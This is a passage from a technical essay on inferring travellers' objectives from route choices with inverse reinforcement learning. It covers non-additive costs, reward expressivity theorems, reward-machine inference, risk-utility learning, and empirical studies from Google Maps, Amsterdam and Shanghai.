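Suppose a trip has two halves, and in each half the driver can take a toll road or a free road. A toll road costs 3 and a free road costs 2, but the operator caps tolls at 3 per trip, so a second toll road costs nothing. With λ = 1, the four routes have these shares:

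| Route | Cost | True share | Share under the additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll, then toll | 3 | 61.0% | 48.0% |
| Toll, then free | 5 | 8.3% | 21.3% |
| Free, then toll | 5 | 8.3% | 21.3% |
| Free, then free | 4 | 22.5% | 9.4% |

The swap test fails because the first and last routes cost 7 together, while the two mixed routes cost 10. In the log, the driver takes the toll road in the second half on 88% of the trips where she took it in the first half, and on only 27% of the others. The observer can also see the size of the failure, which is λ times the logarithm of (0.610 × 0.225)/(0.083 × 0.083). This equals 3, the amount that the cap saves her. After a year of about 250 commutes, the standard error of this estimate would be roughly 0.35, so the observer would not need a long log to detect the failure.

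Suppose an observer fits a separate cost for each link without checking that route costs are additive. The fit looks fine link by link, because maximum-entropy models match the average use of every link, including the toll road's share of 0.693 in each half. Matching that share requires log-odds of ln(0.693/0.307) = 0.81 in favour of the toll road, so the observer infers that a toll road costs 0.81 less than a free one, when it really costs 1 more on its own.

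If the observer knows that the toll is 3, the error appears in the estimated value of time. Avoiding the free road's delay is worth 2 to the driver, but the fitted model implies that it is worth 3.81.

Suppose she makes a shorter trip with only one such choice. The cap makes no difference, so she compares a cost of 3 with a cost of 2 and takes the toll road with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. The additive model predicts 0.69 because its learned rewards include the average benefit of the cap on two-part trips, which is absent here. Longer logs don't correct the error, since the estimate converges to the wrong number.

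### Pooling people who want different things

A failed test doesn't prove that anyone's costs are non-additive. Suppose the toll has no cap and every driver has additive costs, but 70% of drivers take the toll road with probability 0.929 in each half, and the other 30% take it with probability 0.142. For each driver the two halves are independent. In the pooled log, the share of trips with two toll roads is

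0.7 × 0.929² + 0.3 × 0.142² = 0.610

and the other three shares also match those of the driver with the cap. An observer who sees only the pooled log can't distinguish one population from the other. Someone who took the toll road in the first half is probably one of the drivers who like toll roads, so the first choice predicts the second even though it has no effect on it.

Tran and colleagues warn that correlation has several meanings in travel data, which are not interchangeable. They list persistent differences between travellers separately from the correlation that arises because routes share links. They also list other reasons the current state may omit something that affects the onward choice, including habits and information that the analyst doesn't record.

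For this reason, the swap test needs repeated choices by one person. If each driver in the mixed population kept her own log, each log would pass the test. But a driver who is in a hurry on some mornings and relaxed on others is like a small population of drivers, and her log will show the same pattern as the mixed population's. Recording why she is travelling and when she has to arrive accounts for some of this variation.

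An experiment would distinguish the explanations more clearly. Suppose roadworks close the free road in the first half on randomly chosen days, so everyone has to take the toll road. The driver with the cap then takes the toll road in the second half on 88% of those days. In the mixed population, the share in the second half stays at 69%, because being made to take the first toll road doesn't change anyone's taste.

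Pooling drivers can't imitate every non-additive objective if both halves offer the same options and each driver has the same taste in both. In that case, mixing drivers can only make repetition more common, so if people switch more often than independence predicts, there must be another cause, such as a liking for variety. But pooling can also produce too much switching if some drivers prefer the toll road only in the first half and others only in the second.

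### Departures that choices don't reveal

Some objectives are not additive but lead to the same choices as an additive one. If a driver never errs and knows exactly how long every road takes, she takes the fastest route whether she wants to minimise total time, its square, its logarithm or any other increasing function of it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prove more generally that when transitions are deterministic, applying a strictly increasing function to the total reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

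The result requires the cost to be a function of a single sum. Scott and Bernstein's cost isn't, because it combines squared time with tolls, and this is why the best start of a trip could change with its destination. This may rarely matter in practice. They calculated the best routes for 20 trips on a model of the New Jersey highway system with 1,128 links, 110 of them tolled, using a cost of ten times the squared time plus tolls. In 19 of the 20 trips, the best route was the fastest one, so an observer who assumed that drivers minimise time would have predicted those 19 correctly. Their cost function puts heavy weight on time, as they point out, so tolls would have changed more routes if time had been given less weight.

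Noisy choices reveal the shape of the function. Suppose each half of a trip takes 1 unit of time on the quick road or 2 on the slow road, the driver's cost is the square of the total time, and λ = 4. The best plan is to take the quick road twice, whether her cost is the total or its square. But with the squared cost, taking the slow road in the second half raises her cost from 4 to 9 after a quick first half, and from 9 to 16 after a slow one. She therefore takes the quick road in the second half on 78% of trips with a quick first half and 85% of trips with a slow one. Under any additive cost, these two percentages would be equal.

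Uncertain outcomes can have the same effect on someone who never errs. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the gamble if they have already earned €1,000, and the certain €50 if they have earned nothing. The choice depends on past earnings, so no policy based only on the current state can describe it. They base this expectation on intuition and a long literature on risk, not on their own experiment.

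One common form of risk aversion goes unnoticed anyway. Suppose a driver minimises the expected value of exp(total cost). The cost she has already incurred multiplies every option by the same factor, so it doesn't affect what she does next. Consider again the tunnel that costs 1 when clear and 6 when jammed, with even odds, and the road that costs 3. She treats the tunnel as if it had a certain cost of

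ln(½e¹ + ½e⁶) = 5.31

and takes the road. A driver who cares only about the average would also take the road, but she switches to the tunnel once the repair described earlier cuts jams to one trip in ten. For the first driver, the repaired tunnel still counts as 3.76, so she stays on the road. Their logs are identical before the repair, and both fit an additive cost.

### Objectives that no reward function expresses

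Theorists have approached the same limits from the designer's side, asking which tasks a reward can convey to a program. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, so on a road network it amounts to an additive cost. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). It proves that each definition includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

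One of their examples is a task with two states in which the program must choose each action in exactly one state. The swap equation explains why, on a two-part trip, no additive reward can make only the routes that meet such a requirement optimal. Suppose a walker wants exactly one scenic half, so that scenic-then-plain and plain-then-scenic are both optimal, with utility u. The utilities of the other two routes, one with two scenic halves and one with none, must then add up to 2u. Neither can exceed u, so both equal u and these routes are optimal too.

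Whether an additive reward can express a task depends on whether the acceptable routes must be exactly equal or only better than the bad ones. If two scenic halves are also acceptable, and the only bad route is the one with none, no additive reward can make the three good routes exactly equal and the bad one worse. But a reward of 1 per scenic half makes all three better than the bad one. Abel and colleagues prove that this weaker requirement can sometimes be met when the stricter one can't. Some of their tasks are impossible for the rather trivial reason that two policies differ only in a state the program never reaches, so no reward can rank one above the other.

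To find out how common such tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. It is unclear how this applies to what people want, because people's aims aren't random sets of policies. More practically, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a given task has a Markov reward in a given finite environment, and construct one if it does. It does this by solving a linear program, which looks for rewards that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities.

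Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study which familiar objectives Markov rewards cannot express. They show that if two reward functions have the same discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then the total discounted reward under one is a positive multiple of the total under the other, plus a constant. Therefore, none of the standard risk-averse utility functions, such as the logarithm or the exponential, can be written as a new Markov reward. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the condition on the discount factor is necessary.

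The swap equation gives the intuition, at least without discounting. If f(total) is itself a sum over steps, the change in f caused by a given second half can't depend on the first half, which is true only if f is a straight line. The swap equation also explains an exception that Skalse and Abate mention. In an environment shaped like a tree, where each state has only one way in, routes never meet again after they part, so there is nothing to swap. One can then build a Markov reward for any function of the total by adjusting the last step on each branch. They don't find this exception very useful, since such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and produces different behaviour in another one.

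A person or program may also have several objectives, each with its own reward. A single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if that ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the objectives. Except in degenerate cases, it therefore cannot represent putting safety strictly before speed, minimising time subject to a limit on risk, or maximising the outcome for the worst-off passenger.

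For route choice, the result about strict priorities is less restrictive than it sounds. A network without loops has finitely many routes, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in safety between them, and a large enough weight on safety ranks them correctly. But the theorem also covers policies that randomise between routes, and their safety can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no finite weight works for all of them. The case of the worst-off passenger is a problem even for single routes. If each half of a trip can please only one of two passengers, the best plan is to please each of them once, as in the walker's problem with the scenic halves.

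Both papers study rankings of policies or trajectories, which are harder to represent with a reward than what one person does. Skalse and Abate note that there is always a Markov reward that fits a single deterministic policy if the policy depends only on the current state. One example is the reward from the first section, which is 0 for the road a driver takes and −1 for every other road.

Skalse and Abate give the example of an aim that depends on the environment: remaining able to return to the starting point. Suppose a driver avoids any road from which she couldn't turn back. On a given map, an additive cost can express this by penalizing each such road. If the council then opens a link that provides a way back, the penalty on some of those roads should disappear, even though those roads haven't changed. Skalse and Abate prove that every objective of this type has an equivalent Markov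 reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all of them unless the dependence on the environment makes no real difference. Abel and colleagues found that some tasks that are fixed sets or rankings also have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them.

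## Recovering objectives that are not additive

An observer can often recover an objective that isn't additive, but only with extra knowledge. It may be enough to know how often the driver takes each whole route, which part of the past she keeps track of, or only that she keeps track of very little. If the observer already knows her reward, her choices between gambles can reveal her attitude to risk.

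### Giving each route its own utility

Suppose the maximum-entropy rule holds for whole routes, so that a route's share is proportional to exp(u(ζ)/λ). Taking logarithms gives

u(ζ) = λ ln P(ζ) + c

where c is the same for all routes between one origin and one destination. An observer who knows λ and every share therefore knows every path utility, up to one constant for each origin and destination.

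In the capped-toll example from the previous section, λ is 1 and the logarithms of the four shares are −0.49, −2.49, −2.49 and −1.49. If the observer learns from another source that the trip with two free roads costs 4, then c is −2.51 and the four costs are 3, 5, 5 and 4. The cap causes no difficulty because the calculation does not require the utilities to be sums.

However, this model fits any log in which every route has a positive share. With R routes there are R − 1 independent shares and R − 1 differences in utility, so the data can't contradict the model. It supports a few forecasts, such as the effect of closing a road or adding a known toll to some routes. But it gives no information about a new road or a trip to a destination that isn't in the log.

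Since real networks have far too many routes for a log to cover, the observer also has to assume that the utility depends on a few features of the route:

u(ζ) = θ·F(ζ)

These features can describe the route as a whole, such as its most dangerous stretch, the square of its travel time, or whether it reaches the fare cap. For the capped toll, it is enough to use the number of toll roads and whether there are two of them. Each toll road costs 1 more than the free road it replaces, and having two saves 3. The observer can estimate both weights from the four shares and use the remaining equation, which requires the two mixed routes to have equal shares, as a check.

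As with additive costs, we can identify a feature's weight only if the feature varies across routes that join the same two places. Suppose a cyclist judges a route by its most dangerous stretch, and on every route from her home to work that stretch is the same bridge. We then can't learn from her commute how much she minds danger. We might learn it from her trips to the shops, if the most dangerous stretch is worse on some of those routes than on others. Trips to new destinations can therefore help here, whereas they left the potentials free in the additive model with a separate cost for each link. They help only because we assume that she gives danger the same weight on every trip.

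The main risk is that the observer chooses the wrong features. In the toll example, leaving out the second feature gives the additive fit again, with its wrong value of time. Features of whole routes also make the model harder to compute, because the soft Bellman equation no longer applies.

### Recording the part of the past that matters

The computation becomes easy again if the observer adds the relevant part of the past to the state. In the capped-toll example, all that matters about the first half of the trip is whether the driver has paid a toll. The observer can therefore split the middle junction into two augmented states, "paid" and "not paid", so that each road has a fixed cost in each state. The cost of a trip is then a sum again, and all the earlier results on additive costs apply to the enlarged network.

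The formula for how many numbers choices reveal, E − V + 1, still applies when the state includes a record of the first toll. Without the record, the network has four links (E) and three junctions (V), so choices reveal two numbers. With it, the network has six links and four states, so choices reveal three. The additive model missed the third, which is the effect of the first toll on the second choice.

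The record also adds a potential that choices don't determine. Each route has the same total under both sets of costs in the table, and therefore the same share.

| Road | Actual cost | Shifted cost |
|---|---|---|
| First half, toll | 3 | 0 |
| First half, free | 2 | 2 |
| Second half, toll, already paid | 0 | 3 |
| Second half, free, already paid | 2 | 5 |
| Second half, toll, not paid | 3 | 3 |
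| Second half, free, not paid | 2 | 2 |

In the last column, the first toll road is free, but using it adds 3 to the cost of each later road, so the driver in effect pays for the first road later in the trip.

The difference matters if the driver makes a shorter trip that ends at the midpoint. The actual costs imply that she takes the toll road 27% of the time, and the shifted costs imply 88%. In an ordinary additive network, both sets would give the same forecast for the shorter trip, because all routes would end in the same state. Here some end in "paid" and others in "not paid", and the potentials of those two states can differ. So including the correct memory isn't enough to fix the forecast that the additive model got wrong. The observer also needs data on short trips, or has to assume that the toll road costs the same in either half when the driver hasn't yet paid. The observer can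 already forecast a short trip over the second half alone, because the driver starts it without having paid, and the long trips show that she then takes the toll road 27% of the time.

Turn penalties work in the same way, with the last road as the record. Take the junction from the previous section, where roads come in from the west and the south and go out to the east and the north. Once each incoming road has its own state, the observer gets two numbers from choices at the junction instead of one. The observer can learn from them that the left turn and the right turn together cost 1 more than the two straight crossings, but the whole 1 could belong to either turn. Moving it from the left turn to the right turn does not change behaviour if the cost of the road from the south falls by 1 and the cost of the road to the north rises by 1.

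Assuming that all left turns in a town have the same penalty, and that all right turns do too, is not always enough to identify each penalty. On a grid where people travel only north and east, left and right turns alternate, so all routes with the same first and last roads have the same number of left turns minus right turns. Comparing these routes reveals only the sum of the two penalties. To separate the penalties, the observer has to compare routes that begin or end differently, and needs to know the rewards for those first and last roads.

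The amount of memory needed depends on the objective. If a cyclist grades danger from 1 to 5, the worst grade so far takes five values, so each junction becomes at most five states. For a deadline on a one-hour trip, recording the time to the minute turns a town of 3,000 junctions into a network of about 180,000 states. At the extreme, the record could be the entire route so far. Routes that diverge then don't meet again until the destination, the count E − V + 1 becomes R − 1, and the observer must again recover a separate utility for each route.

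Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the record is missing. In a simulated office, an agent had to fetch coffee and take it to a desk, do the same with the mail, deliver both, or visit four places in order. Two standard methods, one of them maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the agent's observations alone, failed at all four tasks, though they succeeded at a simple one that only required reaching one place. The failures are to be expected, since a reward that depends only on location is the same whether the agent arrives with coffee or without it.

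The paper's own method succeeded at all four. It first learned a small automaton, a device with a few internal states that change as the agent passes labelled places, and then ran the maximum-entropy method on pairs of observation and automaton state. It searched for the automaton that left the fewest possibilities for the next label. This is a sensible way to find memory that helps with prediction, but the agent's objective won't always depend on the same memory.

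### When the observer doesn't know what the driver remembers

A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs rewards. It has a finite number of nodes, one of which is the starting node, and a list of labels for places, such as "toll" and "free". When the person reaches a labelled place, the current node and the label together determine the reward and the next node. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable RL* gives an example as a twelve-line program for patrolling four places, A, B, C and D. A single variable counts how many places the agent has visited in the right order, and the program gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches D after the other three.

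Designers first used reward machines to specify tasks for reinforcement learning. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* showed that a program could learn one from its own experience. The inverse problem is harder because the observer sees neither the rewards nor the nodes. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, give conditions under which an observer can learn a suitable machine from behaviour. They assume the person knows the whole machine and follows the maximum-entropy model. The observer must know the transition probabilities, the label of every state, and an upper limit on the number of nodes.

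The observer can see the probability of each action in each state after each sequence of labels, which Shehab and colleagues call the prefix tree policy. For the capped toll, this policy includes the driver's 88% probability of taking the second toll road after the label "toll" and 27% probability after "free". Two machines that lead to the same prefix tree policy in a given environment are policy-equivalent there, and even unlimited behaviour from that environment cannot distinguish them. For a machine with one node, this reduces to the ambiguity of ordinary rewards, so the ambiguity from the potentials in the earlier sections remains.

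The method relies on the fact that if the person behaves differently in the same state after two label sequences, those sequences must have led to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of sequences a negative example. The reverse doesn't hold, since a person may behave identically at two different nodes.

The method finds a machine by solving a satisfiability problem, which means checking whether some assignment of true and false meets a list of logical conditions. Each variable stands for a possible arrow, such as "label k leads from node i to node j". The conditions require every node to have exactly one arrow for each label, and the two sequences in every negative example to end at different nodes. For tasks in which it doesn't matter how long the person spends on each stage, an optional condition requires that if a label leads into a node, repeating that label leaves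 the machine there. A solver looks for a machine with one node, then two, and so on until it finds one that meets all the conditions. The rewards then come from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on pairs of state and node.

On the capped-toll trip, "toll" and "free" form a negative example, so one node isn't enough. With two nodes and the optional condition, four machines fit. The true one records whether the driver has paid any toll on this trip, and the second records whether her last road was a toll road. The third records whether she has taken any free road on this trip, and the fourth records whether her last road was free. These last two reproduce the log if a toll road always costs 1.5 and a free road costs 3.5 the first time and 0.5 the second.

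For each machine, the costs are now determined up to a constant per road, because a label must have the same reward wherever it occurs at a given node. The observer can no longer move the toll of 3 into the second half of the trip. But the choice of machine matters as much as that potential did. For a trip over the first half alone, the machines that record toll roads predict that the driver takes the toll road 27% of the time, and those that record free roads predict 88%.

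Longer trips would distinguish the true machine from the other three. Suppose the trip had a third part, and she had taken a toll road and then a free one in the first two. Under the true machine, she would take the toll road next 88% of the time, because she has already reached the cap. Under the other three, she would take it 27% of the time.

Shehab and colleagues prove that sequences of length |S|M² are enough in general, where |S| is the number of states and M is an upper bound on the number of nodes in the true machine. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, the state and the two nodes together can take at most |S|M² combinations, so a longer sequence must repeat one. Cutting out the loop between the repeats gives a shorter sequence that ends at the same combination. Any long sequence that would expose a wrong candidate therefore has a shorter version that also exposes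 it.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and the tests needed much shorter sequences. In the patrol task on a grid of 16 cells, the bound for four nodes is 256 labels, but sequences of up to six were enough. The solver found six machines, all of them the true one with the nodes renamed. The optional condition reduced the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264. With a hallway added between the rooms, the method needed sequences of up to nine labels, because getting from one room to the next takes more steps. The method also recovered the machine for a block-stacking task with 60 states.

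Recovery was less successful on a second stacking task, in which the robot had to build one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeded, it earned 1 at every later step. If it passed through the forbidden arrangement, it earned 0.2 immediately and nothing afterwards. In both cases its later actions could not change its reward, so it acted at random, and its behaviour looked the same after success as after failure. More than 1,000 machines with four nodes, the true number, fitted this behaviour, but only one with three nodes did, not counting copies with the nodes renamed.

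A smaller machine can do this by giving success and failure the same final node. The discount factor was 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth the same as a single reward of 10 on arrival, and the whole difference between the two outcomes can go into the reward for entering the node. This doesn't affect predictions of the robot's behavior, but an observer interested in how things turned out for a person would have a model that doesn't distinguish the two outcomes once they have happened. Choosing the machine with the fewest nodes simplifies the answer without making it more likely to be correct.

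These experiments used exact policies computed from known machines. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the results to demonstrations and adds tests on a robotic arm and on data from real mice.

Requiring the labels in advance is a strong assumption. Someone who labels roads "toll" and "free" has assumed that the driver keeps track of tolls, and if she cares about passing a school instead, no reward machine built on those labels will capture that. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops this requirement. The observer records the full sequence of states, and the solver searches for the labels and the machine together. The bound of |S|M² still applies.

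On the patrol grid, the method recovered both the rooms and the machine from sequences of up to nine states. The 36 solutions differed only in naming, with six ways to name the nodes and six ways to name the labels. In a warehouse task with a pick-up point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, the method correctly gave each of these its own label and grouped the remaining cells together.

This method requires a huge number of comparisons. The patrol task produced about 414 million negative examples, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes. To reduce the number, Shehab and colleagues let the observer ask how the person would act after chosen histories. The best questions compare two histories that about half of the remaining candidate machines send to the same node and the other half send to different nodes. If the person acts differently after the two histories, about half the candidates are eliminated.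 This brought the negative examples down to 292,000 and halved the running time. Starting from 1,152 candidates, the larger of the two versions they tried reached the correct set in about 97% of 30 runs. Choosing questions at random left an average of 378 candidates.

Such questions are easier to ask of a simulated robot than of a commuter, who would have to drive some unusual routes to answer them. Shehab and colleagues describe their framework as a foundational step and leave robustness to finite data for later work. That description seems right, because the method treats any difference between two action probabilities as proof of different nodes. With a real log, the observer must first decide which differences are due to chance, and mistaking even one of these for a real difference can force an extra node into the machine.

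Pooling people causes the same problem here as in the swap test. The solver would fit a two-node machine to the previous section's mixed population, although none of those drivers had a cap or a memory. A driver can also behave as if she had memory because she learns something on the way, for example from a radio report that the free road is jammed. Shehab and colleagues list incomplete information as a separate reason for needing memory, and their method addresses only memory that belongs to the task.

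### Learning an attitude to risk

For someone who cares about a function of her total reward, the observer already knows what to record, namely the running total. Lazzati and Metelli study a person who chooses the policy that maximises

E[ U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H) ]

where H is the number of steps and U is an increasing utility function. If U bends downwards, she is averse to risk, and if it bends upwards, she seeks it. Adding a constant to U or multiplying it by a positive number changes nothing, so they fix its value at the lowest and highest possible totals.

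An observer might want to infer the utility function U given the reward r, r given U, or both at once. Lazzati and Metelli consider the last problem the most interesting and the hardest, but they solve the first, finding which utility functions fit the behaviour. They assume that the person never makes mistakes, so each choice gives only an inequality that U must satisfy.

Suppose a driver's known reward is the number of minutes she saves compared with the slowest route, up to 20, and her utility U increases with that reward, with U(0) = 0 and U(20) = 20. She takes a back road that always saves 10 minutes over a motorway that saves 20 minutes half the time and none otherwise. The motorway's expected utility is 10, so her choice shows that U(10) is at least 10. Since U is increasing, U(10) must also be below 20, but it could be any value in that range.

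If better traffic control then makes the motorway clear 80% of the time, the motorway's expected utility rises to 16. A driver with U(10) = 12 switches to the motorway, but one with U(10) = 18 stays on the back road. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when the observer wants to predict behaviour under new transition probabilities or a new reward, two utility functions that fit the same log may have no optimal policy in common in the new setting.

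Imitation can fail even in the original setting. Suppose a program uses U(10) = 10.1, which also fits the log. Under this value, taking the motorway lowers expected utility by only 0.1, so a program that accepts nearly optimal plans might well take it. If the driver's real value is U(10) = 18, the same plan lowers her expected utility by 8. Lazzati and Metelli prove a general version of this result, and also show that feasible utility functions can assign different values to the same policy. They note that a program that only has to imitate can avoid the problem by copying the policy directly.

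Logs from several environments narrow the range of possible U, because U has to fit all of them. If the observer could vary the chance of a clear motorway until the driver was indifferent, that chance times 20 would equal U(10). Finding U(5) would take another series of choices with different stakes. Lazzati and Metelli prove that seeing all of a person's optimal policies under every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards determines U completely. No observer will ever have that much data, and the theorem does not establish how much less would be enough.

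Two algorithms work with finite logs. CATY-UL takes a proposed utility function and estimates how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible under it, summed over the environments. It accepts the function if the shortfall is small enough. TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility function that fits the behaviour. In each round, it computes the best policy under its current guess and compares the totals that policy achieves with those the person achieves. It then raises the utility of totals the person reaches more often than the policy does and lowers the utility of those she reaches less often. Both algorithms round the running total to a grid, because the number of exact totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

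In a test of the model, 15 members of the researchers' lab described what they would do in a five-step problem with money at stake, depending on how much they had collected so far. Ten gave answers that depended on the money collected, which a reward that depends only on the current state and step cannot explain. This supports the idea that people keep a running total, but the sample is small and the participants described choices instead of making them. The count of ten would also include anyone who answered inconsistently.

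TRACTOR-UL converged fastest with very large steps when it ran on the participants' answers. Lazzati and Metelli attribute this to the large number of utility functions that fit data from a single environment, which lets even a crude search reach one quickly. In simulations with several environments, smaller steps could work better.

Noisy choices can reveal the shape of U without any gambles, as they did for the previous section's driver who minimised squared time. Plotting λ ln P(ζ) against each route's known travel time shows the curve. But this only measures how much worse she finds each extra unit of time when the times are certain. Using the same curve to predict her choices between gambles requires a separate assumption that it applies to them too.

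Taking the reward as known is reasonable when it is money in an experiment. For a driver, the observer would have to know how she trades minutes against tolls and everything else she cares about, which is what inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer. The observer can't solve this by estimating the reward with a standard method and then looking for U. Standard methods assume that the person maximises expected total reward, so any reward that fits under them also fits with a linear U. The observer would conclude that the previous section's driver, who treats the uncertain tunnel as a certain cost of 5.31, has no aversion to risk and strongly dislikes tunnels.

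## What recorded human routes show

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues fitted the maximum-entropy model to GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They evaluated it partly by the average log probability it gave to held-out trips, a score researchers still report for models that build routes one link at a time. A high score shows that the model predicts trips well, but it can't identify the drivers' reward function, because every reward function in the feasible set gives each trip the same probability. Later studies with far more data have the same problem.

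### Better directions from Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the Google Maps project mentioned in the first section, which fits models of this kind to roads worldwide. Each road segment is a state, about 200 million in all, and each permitted move to the next segment is an action. The project used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from a two-week period. The largest reward model has 360 million parameters. It combines a neural network, whose inputs include predicted travel time, distance and road type, with a separate adjustment for every permitted move.

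Google Maps has to recommend one route, so Barnes and colleagues compute the route with the highest fitted reward and count it as correct only if it matches the traveller's route exactly. Their baseline is the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the fitted reward raises the share of correct driving routes from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, which were tested in only nine cities, the share rises from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of 24.1%. On average, the recommended and actual driving routes share 72% of the links that appear on either one.

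This is a solid improvement in prediction but much weaker evidence about what travellers want. Route choices can't identify all 360 million parameters. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many rewards lead to the same trips, so a method needs some constraint to select one. They start from the hand-tuned baseline, keep every reward at or below zero, and penalise large adjustments to individual moves. The fitted reward depends partly on these decisions. The ambiguity from potential shaping is harmless for giving directions, but it would matter if someone took the fitted number for one road as a measure of how much people dislike driving on it.

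In one example from Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate never closes, so the baseline penalized the road heavily. Travellers used it anyway, and the fitted model gave the gated segment a large positive adjustment. This adjustment improves the directions by correcting a mistake in the map, and it need not mean that travellers like gates.

The data also barely distinguish between assumptions about how people choose. The table gives the share of correct routes in the nine test cities for four methods with the same kind of reward model.

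| Assumed behaviour | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best route | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Bayesian rule: judges each move by the best route that follows it | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy over all routes | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| All routes for a limited number of steps, then the best route | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The last row is Barnes and colleagues' method. It did best with a limit of ten steps, and they suggest that people may plan similarly, approximating what comes after the next part of the trip. But its lead over the next-best method is only about 0.2 percentage points in each column, and their threshold for significance is p < 0.122, looser than the usual 0.05. The Bayesian and maximum-entropy rules can imply different rewards for the same choices, as they did on the five-link network. If both predict routes almost equally well, we can't use accuracy to tell which rewards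 are right.

Another problem is that all the trips come from people who were using Google's navigation. Tran and colleagues object that routes selected by a platform may not reflect the population's preferences. When a driver follows the suggested route, her choice may reflect the preferences built into an earlier version of Google Maps rather than her own. Barnes and colleagues also found that a reward fitted in one region predicts less well in another. They attribute the drop to local preferences, but local map errors and driving conditions could also cause it.

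A reward that is better at finding the best single route can also be worse at predicting how travellers divide between routes. When Barnes and colleagues fitted their method with only the separate adjustments for each move, it matched 49.3% of driving routes in the test cities, compared with 45.5% for a simple linear reward. But the negative log-likelihood, which is high when a model gives low probability to the routes people took, was 26.7 with the separate adjustments and 3.9 with the linear reward. The linear reward would probably have been more useful to a traffic planner who needed to know how many people use the second-best road.

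### A failed fit in Amsterdam

Fitting these models can fail for reasons unrelated to what people want. In *Limitations of Recursive Logit for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bicycle Route Choice*, Koch and Dugundji (2021) tried to explain 29,684 bicycle trips in and around Amsterdam, which volunteers recorded with a phone app during one week in September 2016. They first used an ordinary choice model with a list of generated routes for each trip. Its estimates imply that cyclists favour dedicated cycle paths, water and greenery, and avoid heavy traffic noise. But the coefficient on length is +0.00186 per metre, which, taken literally, means that an extra kilometre with everything else unchanged would make a route 6.4 times as likely.

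Hardly anyone can want a longer route for its own sake. The generated alternatives were all shortest paths under randomly varied costs, so they probably tended to be short. If cyclists took detours for reasons that the other features captured badly, the fitted model would show a preference for length. In Zimmermann and Frejinger's simulation, listing too few routes also reversed the sign of a preference.

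Recursive logit avoids this problem because it doesn't need a list of possible routes. Koch and Dugundji tried it on the whole city's network, with about 46,000 links, then on the centre, with about 4,500, and then on the centre without footpaths. They got no plausible estimates from any of the three networks.

The cause was numerical. If the link penalties are too small, the total weight of looping routes becomes infinite and the linear equations for z(s) = exp(v(s)/λ) have no valid solution. If the penalties are too large, z at a distant junction becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. With travel time as the only feature and no trip longer than 40 links, Koch and Dugundji found that only coefficients between about −18 and −21 worked. When they allowed longer trips, they found no coefficient that worked.

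In a small test grid, giving a single link a positive reward made the solver fail. The paper therefore recommends including only costs in the model, although it notes that cyclists may enjoy a bridge for its view or a park in daylight. In principle, a link can have a positive reward as long as every loop through it has a high enough total cost, because reward shaping can then turn every link into a cost without changing any choices.

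Barnes and colleagues got around the numerical problem by storing the logarithms of the values, which avoids the rounding. They still had to choose starting values carefully, because the maximum-entropy method became unstable when rewards came close to zero. The Amsterdam failure therefore isn't evidence against additive costs for cyclists.

The first model, which produced estimates, was not additive. Most of its features are fractions of the route's length, such as the share on cycle paths, and a fraction of the whole route is not a sum over links. The two models therefore differed in the cost functions they allowed as well as in how they handled the alternatives. No one could run the swap test on one person's choices with these data either, because the provider had removed all information linking trips to the same cyclist.

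### A reward that changes with the destination

The standard maximum-entropy and recursive logit models assume that a road has the same reward wherever the traveller is going. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, drop this assumption by letting the reward for a move depend on the context of the trip. In their experiments, the context features all describe the trip remaining to the taxi's destination: the shortest distance, and the number of links, turns and roads of each type along the way. The context could also include the weather or the driver. They fit the model with the adversarial method described earlier.

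Zhao and Liang used six days of trips by occupied taxis in a part of Shanghai with 712 road links. They excluded trips of fewer than 15 links because around 80% of drivers took the shortest path on those trips and the models hardly differed. This left 24,470 trips to 664 destinations. On trips held back for testing, their model predicted routes significantly better than recursive logit and two models that used lists of routes. It also did better for destinations absent from the training data, even after training on only 100 trips.

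The comparison doesn't establish that taxi drivers' preferences depend on where they are going, because the models differ in several ways. The new one is a neural network, and it uses features of the remaining trip that recursive logit takes into account only indirectly. In preliminary tests, simulated taxis sometimes drove in circles when Zhao and Liang left the destination out of the reward. They think the training method is the likely cause, as it learns by trial and error and doesn't work backwards from the destination.

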